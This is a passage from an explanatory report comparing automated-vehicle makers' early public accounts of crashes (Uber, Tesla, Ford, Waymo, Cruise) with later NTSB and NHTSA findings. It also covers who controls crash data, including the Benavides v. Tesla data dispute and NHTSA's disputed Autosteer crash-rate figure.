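| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane. The system plans to steer around it. |
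| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path. There is no longer room to steer around it, and a one-second delay on braking begins. |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | The delay ends. The system begins to slow the car gently and sounds an alert. |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | No new classification | The operator takes the wheel. |

The operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected an object early but did not correctly predict its path. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, and without them it treated Herzberg as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a new record, the system predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It could have predicted that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only by tracking her continuously as a pedestrian, and it never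 classified her as one.

The system recognised an emergency only after 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds had passed. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the system could still avoid a collision afterwards, it would brake as hard as Uber allowed. Otherwise it would only slow gently, although hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

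The one-second delay, which drew much of the criticism, probably mattered less than the low limits on braking and the seconds lost to misclassification. The car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the delay began. By a rough calculation, if it had started braking at once, but within Uber's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, it would still have hit her at something like 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Full braking could have slowed it much more. The police estimated that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet if the brakes had reached full force instantly, though real brakes take time to do so.

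The NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018 could not yet give the full account. According to Streetsblog (2018), it cited Uber for not enabling emergency braking while the computer was driving. KQED reported that the car had detected the woman about six seconds before hitting her but had not slowed because Uber had disabled emergency braking. According to the final report, the system failed to recognise the danger for more than four seconds, whereas KQED's description suggests that the car recognised a person and kept driving.

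Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking might have provided another chance to avoid the crash, but Uber's setup switched both off whenever its system was driving and didn't replace everything they did. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection.

The remaining safeguard was the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. Uber had previously put two employees in each car but had cut this to one. A camera pointed at the operator allowed managers to check whether operators were watching the road, but they rarely did. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not properly assessed the risks of its tests or recognised how easily operators become complacent, and attributed both failures to an inadequate safety culture.

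Even so, the NTSB's probable cause begins with the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It then lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

An account that blamed only the operator would have correctly identified the NTSB's leading cause, but it would have given Uber little to do except replace her. Uber in fact changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also made Volvo's safety systems available again, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring both operators' attention in real time. When the NTSB presented its findings in November 2019,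 Uber expressed regret and praised the investigation's thoroughness, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

### Ford's BlueCruise crashes, 2024

The drivers in the two BlueCruise crashes, in San Antonio on February 24, 2024, and in Philadelphia on March 3, failed to supervise the system. The NTSB concluded on March 31, 2026, that both had relied too heavily on the automation.

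Besides the weaknesses in driver monitoring, the NTSB identified other problems that Ford could fix. Drivers could turn off Ford's automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise hands-free, and they could set the cruise control as much as 20 mph above the speed limit. Although the Philadelphia driver chose to speed, Ford had decided how far above the limit the cruise control could be set. The NTSB asked Ford to change BlueCruise to reduce excessive speeding and improve driver attention.

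Federal regulators share responsibility, because no performance standard forbade any of this. The NTSB called for standards as well as changes at Ford. A company that follows the rules can fairly say so, but compliance does not explain why neither car braked or steered before hitting a stationary vehicle.

After the Tesla crash in Williston, the NTSB asked manufacturers for a better measure of attention than hands on the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise tracked where the driver was looking, but it failed to recognise that a driver was looking at a phone held up in front of the road. Even with better monitoring hardware, investigators still needed to examine how people used it.

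### Whether the NTSB simply asks a different question

A company could object that none of these comparisons is fair, because the NTSB looks for ways to prevent the next crash, while a company accused of killing someone addresses who was at fault. Their accounts can therefore differ even when both are honest.

The NTSB's reports support much of this objection. Each states that the agency "does not assign fault or blame", and federal law keeps the reports out of civil suits for damages. The agency can therefore list a distracted driver, a weak alert and a broken road barrier together without deciding who should pay.

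Other authorities asked different questions about the same crashes and reached conclusions that favoured the companies. NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in January 2017 after finding no defect and no incident in which the system had failed to perform as designed. Eight months later, the NTSB found that this design had contributed to Brown's death. The two findings are compatible, because a system can work as designed and still encourage people to stop watching the road. In the Tempe case, KQED (2019) reported that an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The NTSB later criticised the company's safety culture at length.

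The NTSB's emphasis is not neutral either. Its main tool is the recommendation, and it can do far more with a recommendation to Tesla than with one to a driver who has died, so it has a reason to look for causes that an organisation could remove. It also has to judge which factors to put first. It led with Autopilot in Mountain View, the operator in Tempe and the truck drivers in Williston and Delray Beach, but reasonable investigators might have ordered the factors in each crash differently. A difference between a company's list of causes and the NTSB's is therefore not enough to show that the company was dishonest.

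But the objection excuses less in the Mountain View crash than in the others. Tesla did argue about fault, writing that "the fundamental premise of both moral and legal liability is a broken promise" and that it had broken none. But in the same statement it also made a claim about cause, that the crash could have happened only if Huang was inattentive. Tesla was right that he must have been inattentive, but wrong if it meant that this explained the crash, because an inattentive driver in a car that kept to its lane would have driven past the barrier.

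Omitting the times of the warnings distorted the argument about fault as well as the argument about prevention. A driver who ignores an alarm five seconds before hitting a barrier is much more to blame than one whose last alarm sounded fifteen minutes earlier. By April 10, at least two outlets had told readers that the warnings came just before the crash. Tesla's statement that day again cited "multiple warnings" without giving their times, and according to Korosec a spokesman declined to say how many there had been. This doesn't prove that anyone at Tesla meant to mislead. The people drafting the statement may not have known the times, or may have been wary of publishing more data during an investigation. But Tesla could have given the times without accepting the NTSB's view of the cause.

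## Cases where the company's facts held up

Sometimes the developer gets the early facts right when someone else doesn't. After a crash in Spring, Texas, police believed that nobody had been at the wheel of a Tesla, but the company's account turned out to be correct.

### Spring, Texas, 2021

At about 9:07 p.m. on April 17, 2021, a Tesla Model S ran off a residential road in Spring, a suburb of Houston, after traveling about 550 feet. It hit a tree and caught fire, and the owner and his passenger died. Shepardson and Jin, reporting for Reuters, recalled that the police theory that no one was in the driver's seat drew widespread coverage and raised questions about Autopilot.

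Elon Musk replied that Autopilot could not have been engaged. On an earnings call ten days after the crash, Tesla said a study with investigators had shown that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, "did not and could not engage on the road condition". Claims Journal's *Automated Steering 'Not Available' on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* reports both statements and the NTSB's preliminary findings of May 2021. Footage from the owner's home security cameras showed him getting into the driver's seat. The NTSB took a similar car to the road and found Autosteer was not available there.

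The final findings, in February 2023, explained what the police had seen. According to Fortune (2023), the owner had been driving and apparently moved to the back seat after the impact threw him into the air bag and bent the steering wheel. The NTSB found no use of Autopilot at any time while he owned the car. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as his excessive speed and loss of control while impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines.

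Tesla was right on the main question. The police, who had no obvious stake in the answer, got it wrong because they inferred who had been driving from where they found the bodies. The NTSB took almost 22 months to publish its full explanation.

Musk's statement could have been true even if cruise control had been setting the car's speed, because a Tesla counts as being on Autopilot only when both Autosteer and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed, are on. The NTSB's road test showed that a driver could turn on cruise control at that spot (NTSB, 2021). But cruise control would not have taken the car above 30 mph there, and the car reached 67 mph, so cruise control cannot explain the speed.

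The fire had destroyed the car's storage device and damaged the module that records speed and seat-belt use. *Tesla Autopilot Not at Fault in Fatal Crash, Safety Probe Finds* (Hope, 2023) notes that the finding on Autopilot drew partly on data from Tesla. If that had been the only evidence, the NTSB would largely have been repeating the company's account. But the home security footage and the road test, which Tesla did not control, supported the same finding.

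The NTSB also drew lessons that the public would not have learned from a denial about Autopilot. It repeated its support for technology that detects drunk drivers or discourages speeding, and for clearer instructions to firefighters on handling electric car fires. Those lessons apply to every manufacturer, so they are not a criticism of what Tesla said.

### Katy, Texas, 2026

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove through a junction in Katy, near Houston, crossed a lawn and went through the brick wall of a house. The car killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in her front room. The driver told police that he had turned on Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, according to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

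Tesla did not answer reporters' questions, but its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, posted an explanation on X three days after the crash. He wrote that the driver "manually overrode self-driving" by pressing the accelerator all the way down (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He added that the car had reached 73 mph and that the driver still had his foot on the pedal after the crash.

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), came out on July 15 and closely matches Elluswamy's post. It says that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Covering Katy, a local news site, pointed out that Tesla had released similar information within days of the crash.

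The driver was partly right too, because the NTSB found that he had engaged Full Self-Driving before he overrode it. Transport Topics (2026) reported that Elluswamy said the system "wasn't engaged" at the time of the crash, but the post it quoted says that the driver overrode it. A driver who overrides a running system may be reacting to something it did, or may be confused about who is in control. Investigators could rule out both if the system had been off all along.

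Shepardson reported for Reuters that the preliminary findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash. They do, but nobody has yet explained why he pressed the accelerator. The street ends at a junction where every car has to turn right, and this one went straight on. The NTSB has not said how fast the car was going when he pressed the pedal, how long before the crash he did so, or whether the software was already preparing for the turn. Police reported that he was not drunk. He may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, fallen ill, or meant to speed up. Confusing the pedals would not make the software defective, but the NTSB might still ask whether drivers are more likely to do so after their feet have been idle for a while.

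The NTSB took the pedal figure from data recovered from the car, and Tesla probably relied on the same measurements. Their agreement is good evidence that Tesla reported its data honestly, but weaker evidence that the pedal sensor was right. Video of the car racing across the lawn does make a gentle press seem unlikely. The NTSB released these findings while its investigation was still open and before it had determined the probable cause.

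### Waymo in Santa Monica, 2026

When its robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, Waymo was fairly open by industry standards. It contacted NHTSA the same day, and a spokeswoman told Semafor that the company had also given the details to a local journalist that day. Cruise, by contrast, had not pointed out the worst part of its crash to regulators, who had to notice it themselves.

*A commitment to transparency and road safety*, Waymo's blog post about the crash, compares the car's speed at contact with a human driver's. According to the post, the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while a "fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have made contact at about 14 mph.

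The NTSB has confirmed only one of these figures, the 17 mph, though other details in its preliminary report suggest a low impact speed. The car stopped almost immediately after contact, and the girl fell, walked to the kerb and did not need an ambulance. Those details fit an impact at 6 mph, but they might also fit one at 9 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from a model that Waymo describes as peer-reviewed. Reviewers can establish that a general model's method is reasonable, but they would not have checked the figures Waymo later put into it for this crash.

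A rough calculation makes the 14 mph figure believable. Under constant braking, the distance a car takes to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 14 therefore takes a little over a third of the distance needed to slow from 17 to 6. If both cars brake hard, at about 0.8 g, the robotaxi brakes over about 7 more feet than the human-driven car. A car at 17 mph covers 7 feet in just over a quarter of a second, and an attentive person could easily react that much later than a computer.

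The same relation also gives a comparison that Waymo did not publish. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes the same distance as stopping completely from

√(17² − 6²) = √253 ≈ 15.9 mph.

A robotaxi that arrived at 15 mph and started braking at the same point would therefore have stopped before it reached the girl. Braking at 0.8 g, it would have stopped only about a foot short of her. If the impact speed was below 6 mph, as Waymo's wording implies, the car could have arrived slightly faster than 15.9 mph and still stopped in time.

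This simplification ignores several things. Brakes take time to reach full force. A slower car also covers less ground between detecting a child and starting to brake, which would increase the margin. And the girl was moving quickly, so by the time a slower car arrived, she might have been clear of it or directly in front of the middle of the bonnet.

A slower approach would also have helped a human driver. Under the assumptions above, if the attentive driver in Waymo's comparison takes one second to react, that driver hits the girl at 14 mph after approaching at 17 mph, but stops just in time after approaching at 14 mph.

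Waymo had no legal duty to approach at 15 mph. The 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier and the limit was now 25 mph, though some local coverage got this wrong. A speed of 17 mph at that point does not show that the car had broken the lower limit earlier, because ordinary acceleration could have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in the distance available. The NTSB's preliminary report does not give the car's speed inside the school zone.

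The three speeds in Waymo's post may all be correct. But Waymo compared drivers "in this same situation", with the approach speed fixed at 17 mph. The only difference left was how quickly each driver braked, where a computer has the advantage. That comparison cannot show whether the car should have approached more slowly. NHTSA's inquiry covers that question and what the car did after the impact.

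### Waymo and the Austin school buses

In Austin, Waymo's explanation of a fault has held up better than its claim to have fixed it. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so.

According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened its first inquiry on October 17 in response to media reports that showed a robotaxi driving around a bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. No car hit anyone, so the crash-reporting rules did not apply.

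Waymo explained the behaviour in its December *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus. Waymo wrote that its own monitoring had caught the first known case on September 22, that engineers had found the cause in October, and that every affected car had new software by November 17.

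Waymo's explanation is good because it is specific, attributes the failure to the company's own software, and applies to all 3,067 recalled vehicles. Waymo also reported no collisions, and no later finding has contradicted this.

Austin Independent School District's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated November 20, counted 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year. Five came after a November 5 letter in which, according to the district, Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

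Those five violations do not prove that the new software failed. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the district's videos end on November 14, three days before Waymo finished installing the update. The cars involved may still have had the old version. However, installation only began on November 5, so if Waymo told the district that the problem was solved, that claim was premature.

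On November 24, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would pause its service as requested, had a fix, or planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on December 5. In the same announcement, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

On December 1, another Waymo car passed a school bus that had been showing its red lights for nearly a minute. A district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* said the incident showed that the programming changes had not resolved the problem. Waymo's recall report does not mention this incident. It counts 12 citations "related to this behavior", the last on November 14, while the district had counted 19 violations. Some of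 the other violations may not have led to a citation, or may have had a different cause. A recall report only has to cover the defect it describes, so Waymo's lower count can be accurate and still understate how often its cars passed school buses.

According to an article in the records of the Oregon Legislature, a district official lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test. He said that Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterward.

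On January 12, 2026, a robotaxi passed a stopped school bus for a reason the recall report does not cover. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident from video. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The robotaxi, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out.

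The software fix may have worked as Waymo intended that morning. The car stopped, and it did not determine on its own that it was blocking the bus. But it could not interpret flashing lights and extended stop arms with confidence in clear weather, and Waymo's procedure for resolving the doubt produced the wrong answer. The error put the children at the same risk whether it came from the software or from an employee in Michigan. Blaming the employee alone also has the same weakness as blaming a safety driver, because Waymo decides when the car requests help, what the employee sees and whether a one-word answer is enough.

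How often Waymo's cars depend on such answers is unknown. Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene during an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

Five human drivers also passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. U.S. drivers pass stopped school buses about 39 million times a year, according to an industry survey cited by School Bus Fleet, and Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before it decided on the recall. The comparison with human drivers is relevant, but nobody outside the company can complete it without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encounter. NHTSA requested that number in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident, which would show how many the company found itself.

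The violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, almost three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

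This does not yet establish that the fix failed, because NHTSA still has to determine what caused the later incidents, and some may resemble the one on January 12. The size of the problem is also hard to judge. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) pointed out that NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential, so readers know only that most of the incidents came after the fix.

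Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". The lack of citations may reflect a real improvement, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation if the bus has no camera or nobody reviews the footage.

Outsiders know so much about Waymo's school bus violations in Austin because the school district has cameras on its buses. KXAN's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district put them on the stop arms of all its buses in 2016, long before Waymo's robotaxis were a concern. The cameras record any vehicle that passes, and the ticket goes to the registered owner, which in these cases was Waymo. The district could therefore count and date the violations and check them against Waymo's assurances without asking the company for anything.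 It later became a party to the NTSB's investigation alongside Waymo.

### Why these cases give no rate of misleading accounts

The table compares early public explanations with what investigators later found. The police made the Tempe claim, but they relied on Uber's video and operator.

| Case | First claim | Later finding | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Tesla: neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed a white trailer against a bright sky. | Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing trucks, and the design let the driver disengage. | Accurate, but an incomplete cause |
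| Mountain View, 2018 | Tesla: the driver had received warnings and took no action. | The warnings came more than 15 minutes earlier, and Autopilot steered out of the lane. | Accurate, with important facts missing |
| Tempe, 2018 | Police chief: the crash would have been difficult to avoid. | The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and an attentive operator could probably have avoided her or reduced the impact. | Wrong |
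| Spring, 2021 | Police: nobody was driving. Tesla: Autosteer could not engage. | The owner was driving, without Autopilot. | Police wrong, Tesla right |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Cruise: a human-driven car hit the woman first, and the robotaxi stopped after hitting her. | The robotaxi moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. | Right about the other car, false about the stop, dragging omitted |
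| Austin, 2025–26 | Waymo: the software fixes were sufficient. | Most incidents NHTSA identified came after the fix. Their causes are not yet known. | Assurance in doubt |
| Santa Monica, 2026 | Waymo: the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6, and a human would have hit the girl at 14. | The NTSB has confirmed 17 mph and given no impact speed. | Partly confirmed, with a favourable comparison |
| Katy, 2026 | Tesla: the driver overrode the system with the accelerator. | The NTSB's preliminary report agrees but does not explain why. | Confirmed so far |

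The eight cases are not a sound basis for estimating how often developers mislead the public about crashes. Three are unresolved, and reasonable people could classify several of the others differently. The bigger problem is how these crashes came to be on the list.

The NTSB investigates few road crashes, and it tends to choose those that are severe or unusual, or that might teach something new. NHTSA is also selective about which crashes it investigates in more detail. According to the Associated Press, NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance technology in the past decade, while Tesla has reported nearly 4,000 such crashes since 2021.

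The way investigators choose which accounts to check can badly distort the share they find misleading. Suppose companies write 1,000 first accounts and 50 are misleading. If investigators check 20 of those 50, because something about them looked odd, and 20 of the other 950, they will find that half are misleading, although the true share is 5%. Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 were misleading, but most were convincing enough that nobody looked further. Investigators who checked 20 misleading accounts and 20 accurate ones would again find that half were misleading, which would match the true share.

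A doubtful account of a fatal crash attracts investigators, which makes companies look worse than they are, while an account that successfully hides the role of automation attracts none, which makes them look better. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and adding more well-known crashes to the table would not solve this. Estimating how often first accounts hold up would require drawing crashes at random from all that occur, including any that companies failed to report, and comparing each first account with the underlying data.

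## Who controls the crash data

Checking a first account against the crash data takes someone who can find and read the data. After a Tesla crash, that has often been Tesla itself, so even an independent investigator may see only what the company finds, decodes and hands over.

### What a car records

A modern car can keep several records of a crash. The table shows the usual arrangement, though it varies between manufacturers.

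| Record | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | A few seconds of speed, braking and accelerator use, plus seat belts and air bags | Anyone with legal access and a commercially available tool |
| Driver-assistance or automated-driving logs | Whether the system was on, what it detected, the path it planned, the warnings it gave | Usually only the manufacturer, or a specialist who has worked out the format |
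| Camera video | The view from one or more cameras | Anyone, once somebody has extracted the file |
| Uploads to the company | Copies of some or all of the above | The company, and anyone it gives them to |

In its investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA combined data from event data recorders and vehicle logs to determine what drivers had done before 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver had either not braked or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA also estimated how long the hazard had been visible in 109 incidents, and in 59 of them, it had been visible for at least five seconds.

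The American rule on event data recorders, Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations, does not require cars to have one. If a manufacturer fits one to a light vehicle, the rule specifies what it must record and requires the manufacturer to make sure that a tool for reading it is on sale. For years the rule required five seconds of pre-crash data. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted an amendment extending this to 20 seconds for future vehicles. Neither version requires data on whether driver assistance was on.

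United Nations Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires a separate data storage system for automated driving. The storage system must make a time-stamped entry when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision, and when the driver overrides it. Investigators must be able to read the entries through a standard port, even after a serious crash. The regulation does not cover Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, and the United States does not apply it.

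An American recorder shows how the car was moving, while the UN system shows whether the human or the software was driving. Neither would have explained the Uber crash in Tempe, because neither has to store how the software classified the objects around the car. In 2017, the NTSB listed recorders for automated vehicles among the safety issues in its Williston investigation, but investigators still usually need the manufacturer's logs to learn what the software detected.

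### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through a junction at about 62 mph. The road ended there, and the car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing next to the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

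The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what normally happens to the data after such a crash. The car's Autopilot computer packs the data into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sends it to the company. Tesla's servers unpack the file and index its contents by computer ID and trip ID. Tesla can then make an "augmented" video that shows what the software detected and planned to do.

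Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car's snapshot of crash data reached Tesla within moments and that Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol removed the Autopilot computer and the media unit from the wreck. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026), which draws on court filings and interviews, reports that NTSB staff told him the car would have recorded and transmitted crash data. But only Tesla could decode the format. A Tesla lawyer put Riso in touch with a technician at one of the company's service centres, who told him the file was corrupted. The technician usually handled damaged batteries and had no training in forensic data recovery.

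He later swore that he had never powered up the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. The police had the computer but could not get the snapshot. The lawyer sent Riso the car's infotainment data and video from one forward-facing camera. Riso closed his case more than a year after the crash and wrote in his report that the lawyer had "provided me with important evidence".

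Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. Starting in May 2023, their lawyers asked Tesla for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla searched its servers, found the forward-facing video and some diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had already produced all the log data it had.

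That August, the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the car's two units, which the highway patrol had kept for five years. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla proposed powering on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' expert, a hacker known online as greentheonly, strongly objected. Deleting a file often only marks its space as free, so the contents survive until the computer overwrites them. Starting this computer could trigger automatic updates that would overwrite deleted files.

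Both sides attended an inspection on October 30, 2024. The hacker read the data directly from the chip, without Tesla's software, while a forensics consultant watched and made a copy for each party. The hacker then searched a copy at a Starbucks near Miami airport and within minutes found the snapshot data and the record showing that Tesla had received it.

In the augmented video he made, the software detects a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, and plans a path through the Tahoe. The car gave no forward-collision warning, according to Kushner, and its final alert came 1.65 seconds before impact. At a steady 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in about 1.9 seconds. Braking at 0.8 g, it needs about 160 feet to stop, so full braking at the first detection could just have avoided the Tahoe. Braking from 116 feet would still have cut the impact speed to about 33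 mph. The plaintiffs also said the logs would prove that the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact.

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the company would "never think about hiding" the data, because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs argued that it showed the car failing to warn its driver that the road was ending, and the video is consistent with both readings.

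Tesla said it had not found the snapshot because neither of the two identifiers had turned up in its search. Smith called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Tesla's Autopilot manager testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the data, most likely by accident in a large batch of files. This is hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that it had the data on its servers all along. The deletion may have removed the original package or its index entries but left the unpacked files, though the court did not resolve this.

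The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused in April 2025. She was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information", but she found it negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data. The standard for the penalties they wanted was very high, and they had the data in time for trial. Her ruling therefore does not prove that Tesla's account was right, but it is the best available finding on intent and favours Tesla.

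A case near Houston is another reason for caution about such accusations. Lawyers suing Tesla there alleged in a court filing that the company had probably deleted Autopilot data. According to a correction to Kushner's article, they later said they had found that Tesla had not deleted it.

On August 1, 2025, the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee. Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all. Jurors had heard a good deal about the missing data, and Tesla argued in its motion for a new trial that this evidence had prejudiced them. Bloom upheld the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026.

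Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the court to vacate the verdict. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages. The appeal still appeared to be pending in early December 2026.

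If Tesla's explanation is true, the case is more worrying for investigators, because the company had every reason to look for evidence it considered helpful and still failed to find it on its own servers. A court order or subpoena can compel a company to search, but outsiders still depend on how well it does so. Recovering the data from the car may also be harder next time. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since tightened access, and that he could not extract the same data from a car that crashed today.

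### How NHTSA came to repeat Tesla's number

Regulators depend on company data for statistics as well as for individual crashes. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed its investigation of the Williston crash, used Tesla's data on 43,781 cars to compare how often air bags deployed before and after Tesla installed Autosteer. NHTSA wrote that the crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent", and noted in a footnote that the rates covered all miles driven, whether or not Autopilot was on.

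After Walter Huang's death in Mountain View in March 2018, Tesla told the public that the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40%. Elon Musk also tweeted the finding. NHTSA contradicted this in May, according to Insurance Journal (2018). It said it had made a "cursory comparison" to see whether cars with Autosteer had higher crash rates, and "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". By then, Tesla had been citing the figure as the government's finding for more than a year.

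Quality Control Systems Corp., a small statistics firm in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the underlying data in February 2017. NHTSA refused, saying that releasing the data was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The firm sued and received the data in November 2018, 641 days after its request. It published its reanalysis in 2019 as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*.

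NHTSA had divided the number of air bag deployments by the number of miles driven:

- before Autosteer: 86 deployments / 64.8 million miles = 1.33 per million miles
- after Autosteer: 192 deployments / 235.9 million miles = 0.81 per million miles

In NHTSA's figures, the rate of airbag deployments fell 39% after Tesla installed Autosteer. To separate the miles each car drove before installation from those it drove after, NHTSA needed the car's mileage at installation. Tesla had apparently supplied the last mileage reading before installation and the first one after it. Only 5,714 cars, or 13% of the total, had matching readings and an otherwise complete mileage record. Among those cars, the rate rose 59%, from 0.76 deployments per million miles to 1.21.

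Another 14,260 cars were missing the mileage reading from before Autosteer was installed. NHTSA counted the 15 airbag deployments recorded for these cars before installation but none of the miles they had driven by then, which inflated the pre-Autosteer rate.

Another 8,881 cars had both readings, but with gaps between them totaling roughly 59 million miles. NHTSA left those miles out. The crash rate for this group fell by about 77% if all those miles were driven after installation, but rose by about 60% if they were all driven before. The data did not show which was closer to the truth.

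The 59% increase is not a reliable measure of Autosteer's effect either. It is based on 96 deployments, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 4% increase to more than a doubling. Cars scrapped before Autosteer became available are also missing from the data, which may make the earlier period look safer than it was. Quality Control Systems said it could not judge whether Tesla's data were trustworthy. Its reanalysis shows that the 40% fall depended on how NHTSA handled missing mileage, but it does not show that Autosteer caused crashes.

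Tesla replied that the firm had dismissed all but 5,714 of the cars, and that the miles it analysed were about 0.5% of the miles Teslas had driven by 2019. Electrek's *Claim that Tesla’s crash rate dropped with Autopilot contested, Tesla responds* prints the statement in full. Tesla was right that the subset was small, but the firm went through the other cars in its report and explained what their records lacked. The miles driven since 2016 have no bearing on whether NHTSA's calculation was sound. Tesla also cited its own newer figures, which showed fewer accidents with Autopilot on, but outsiders could not check those either. NHTSA told Autocar that it was reviewing the report "with interest" and would comment "as appropriate".

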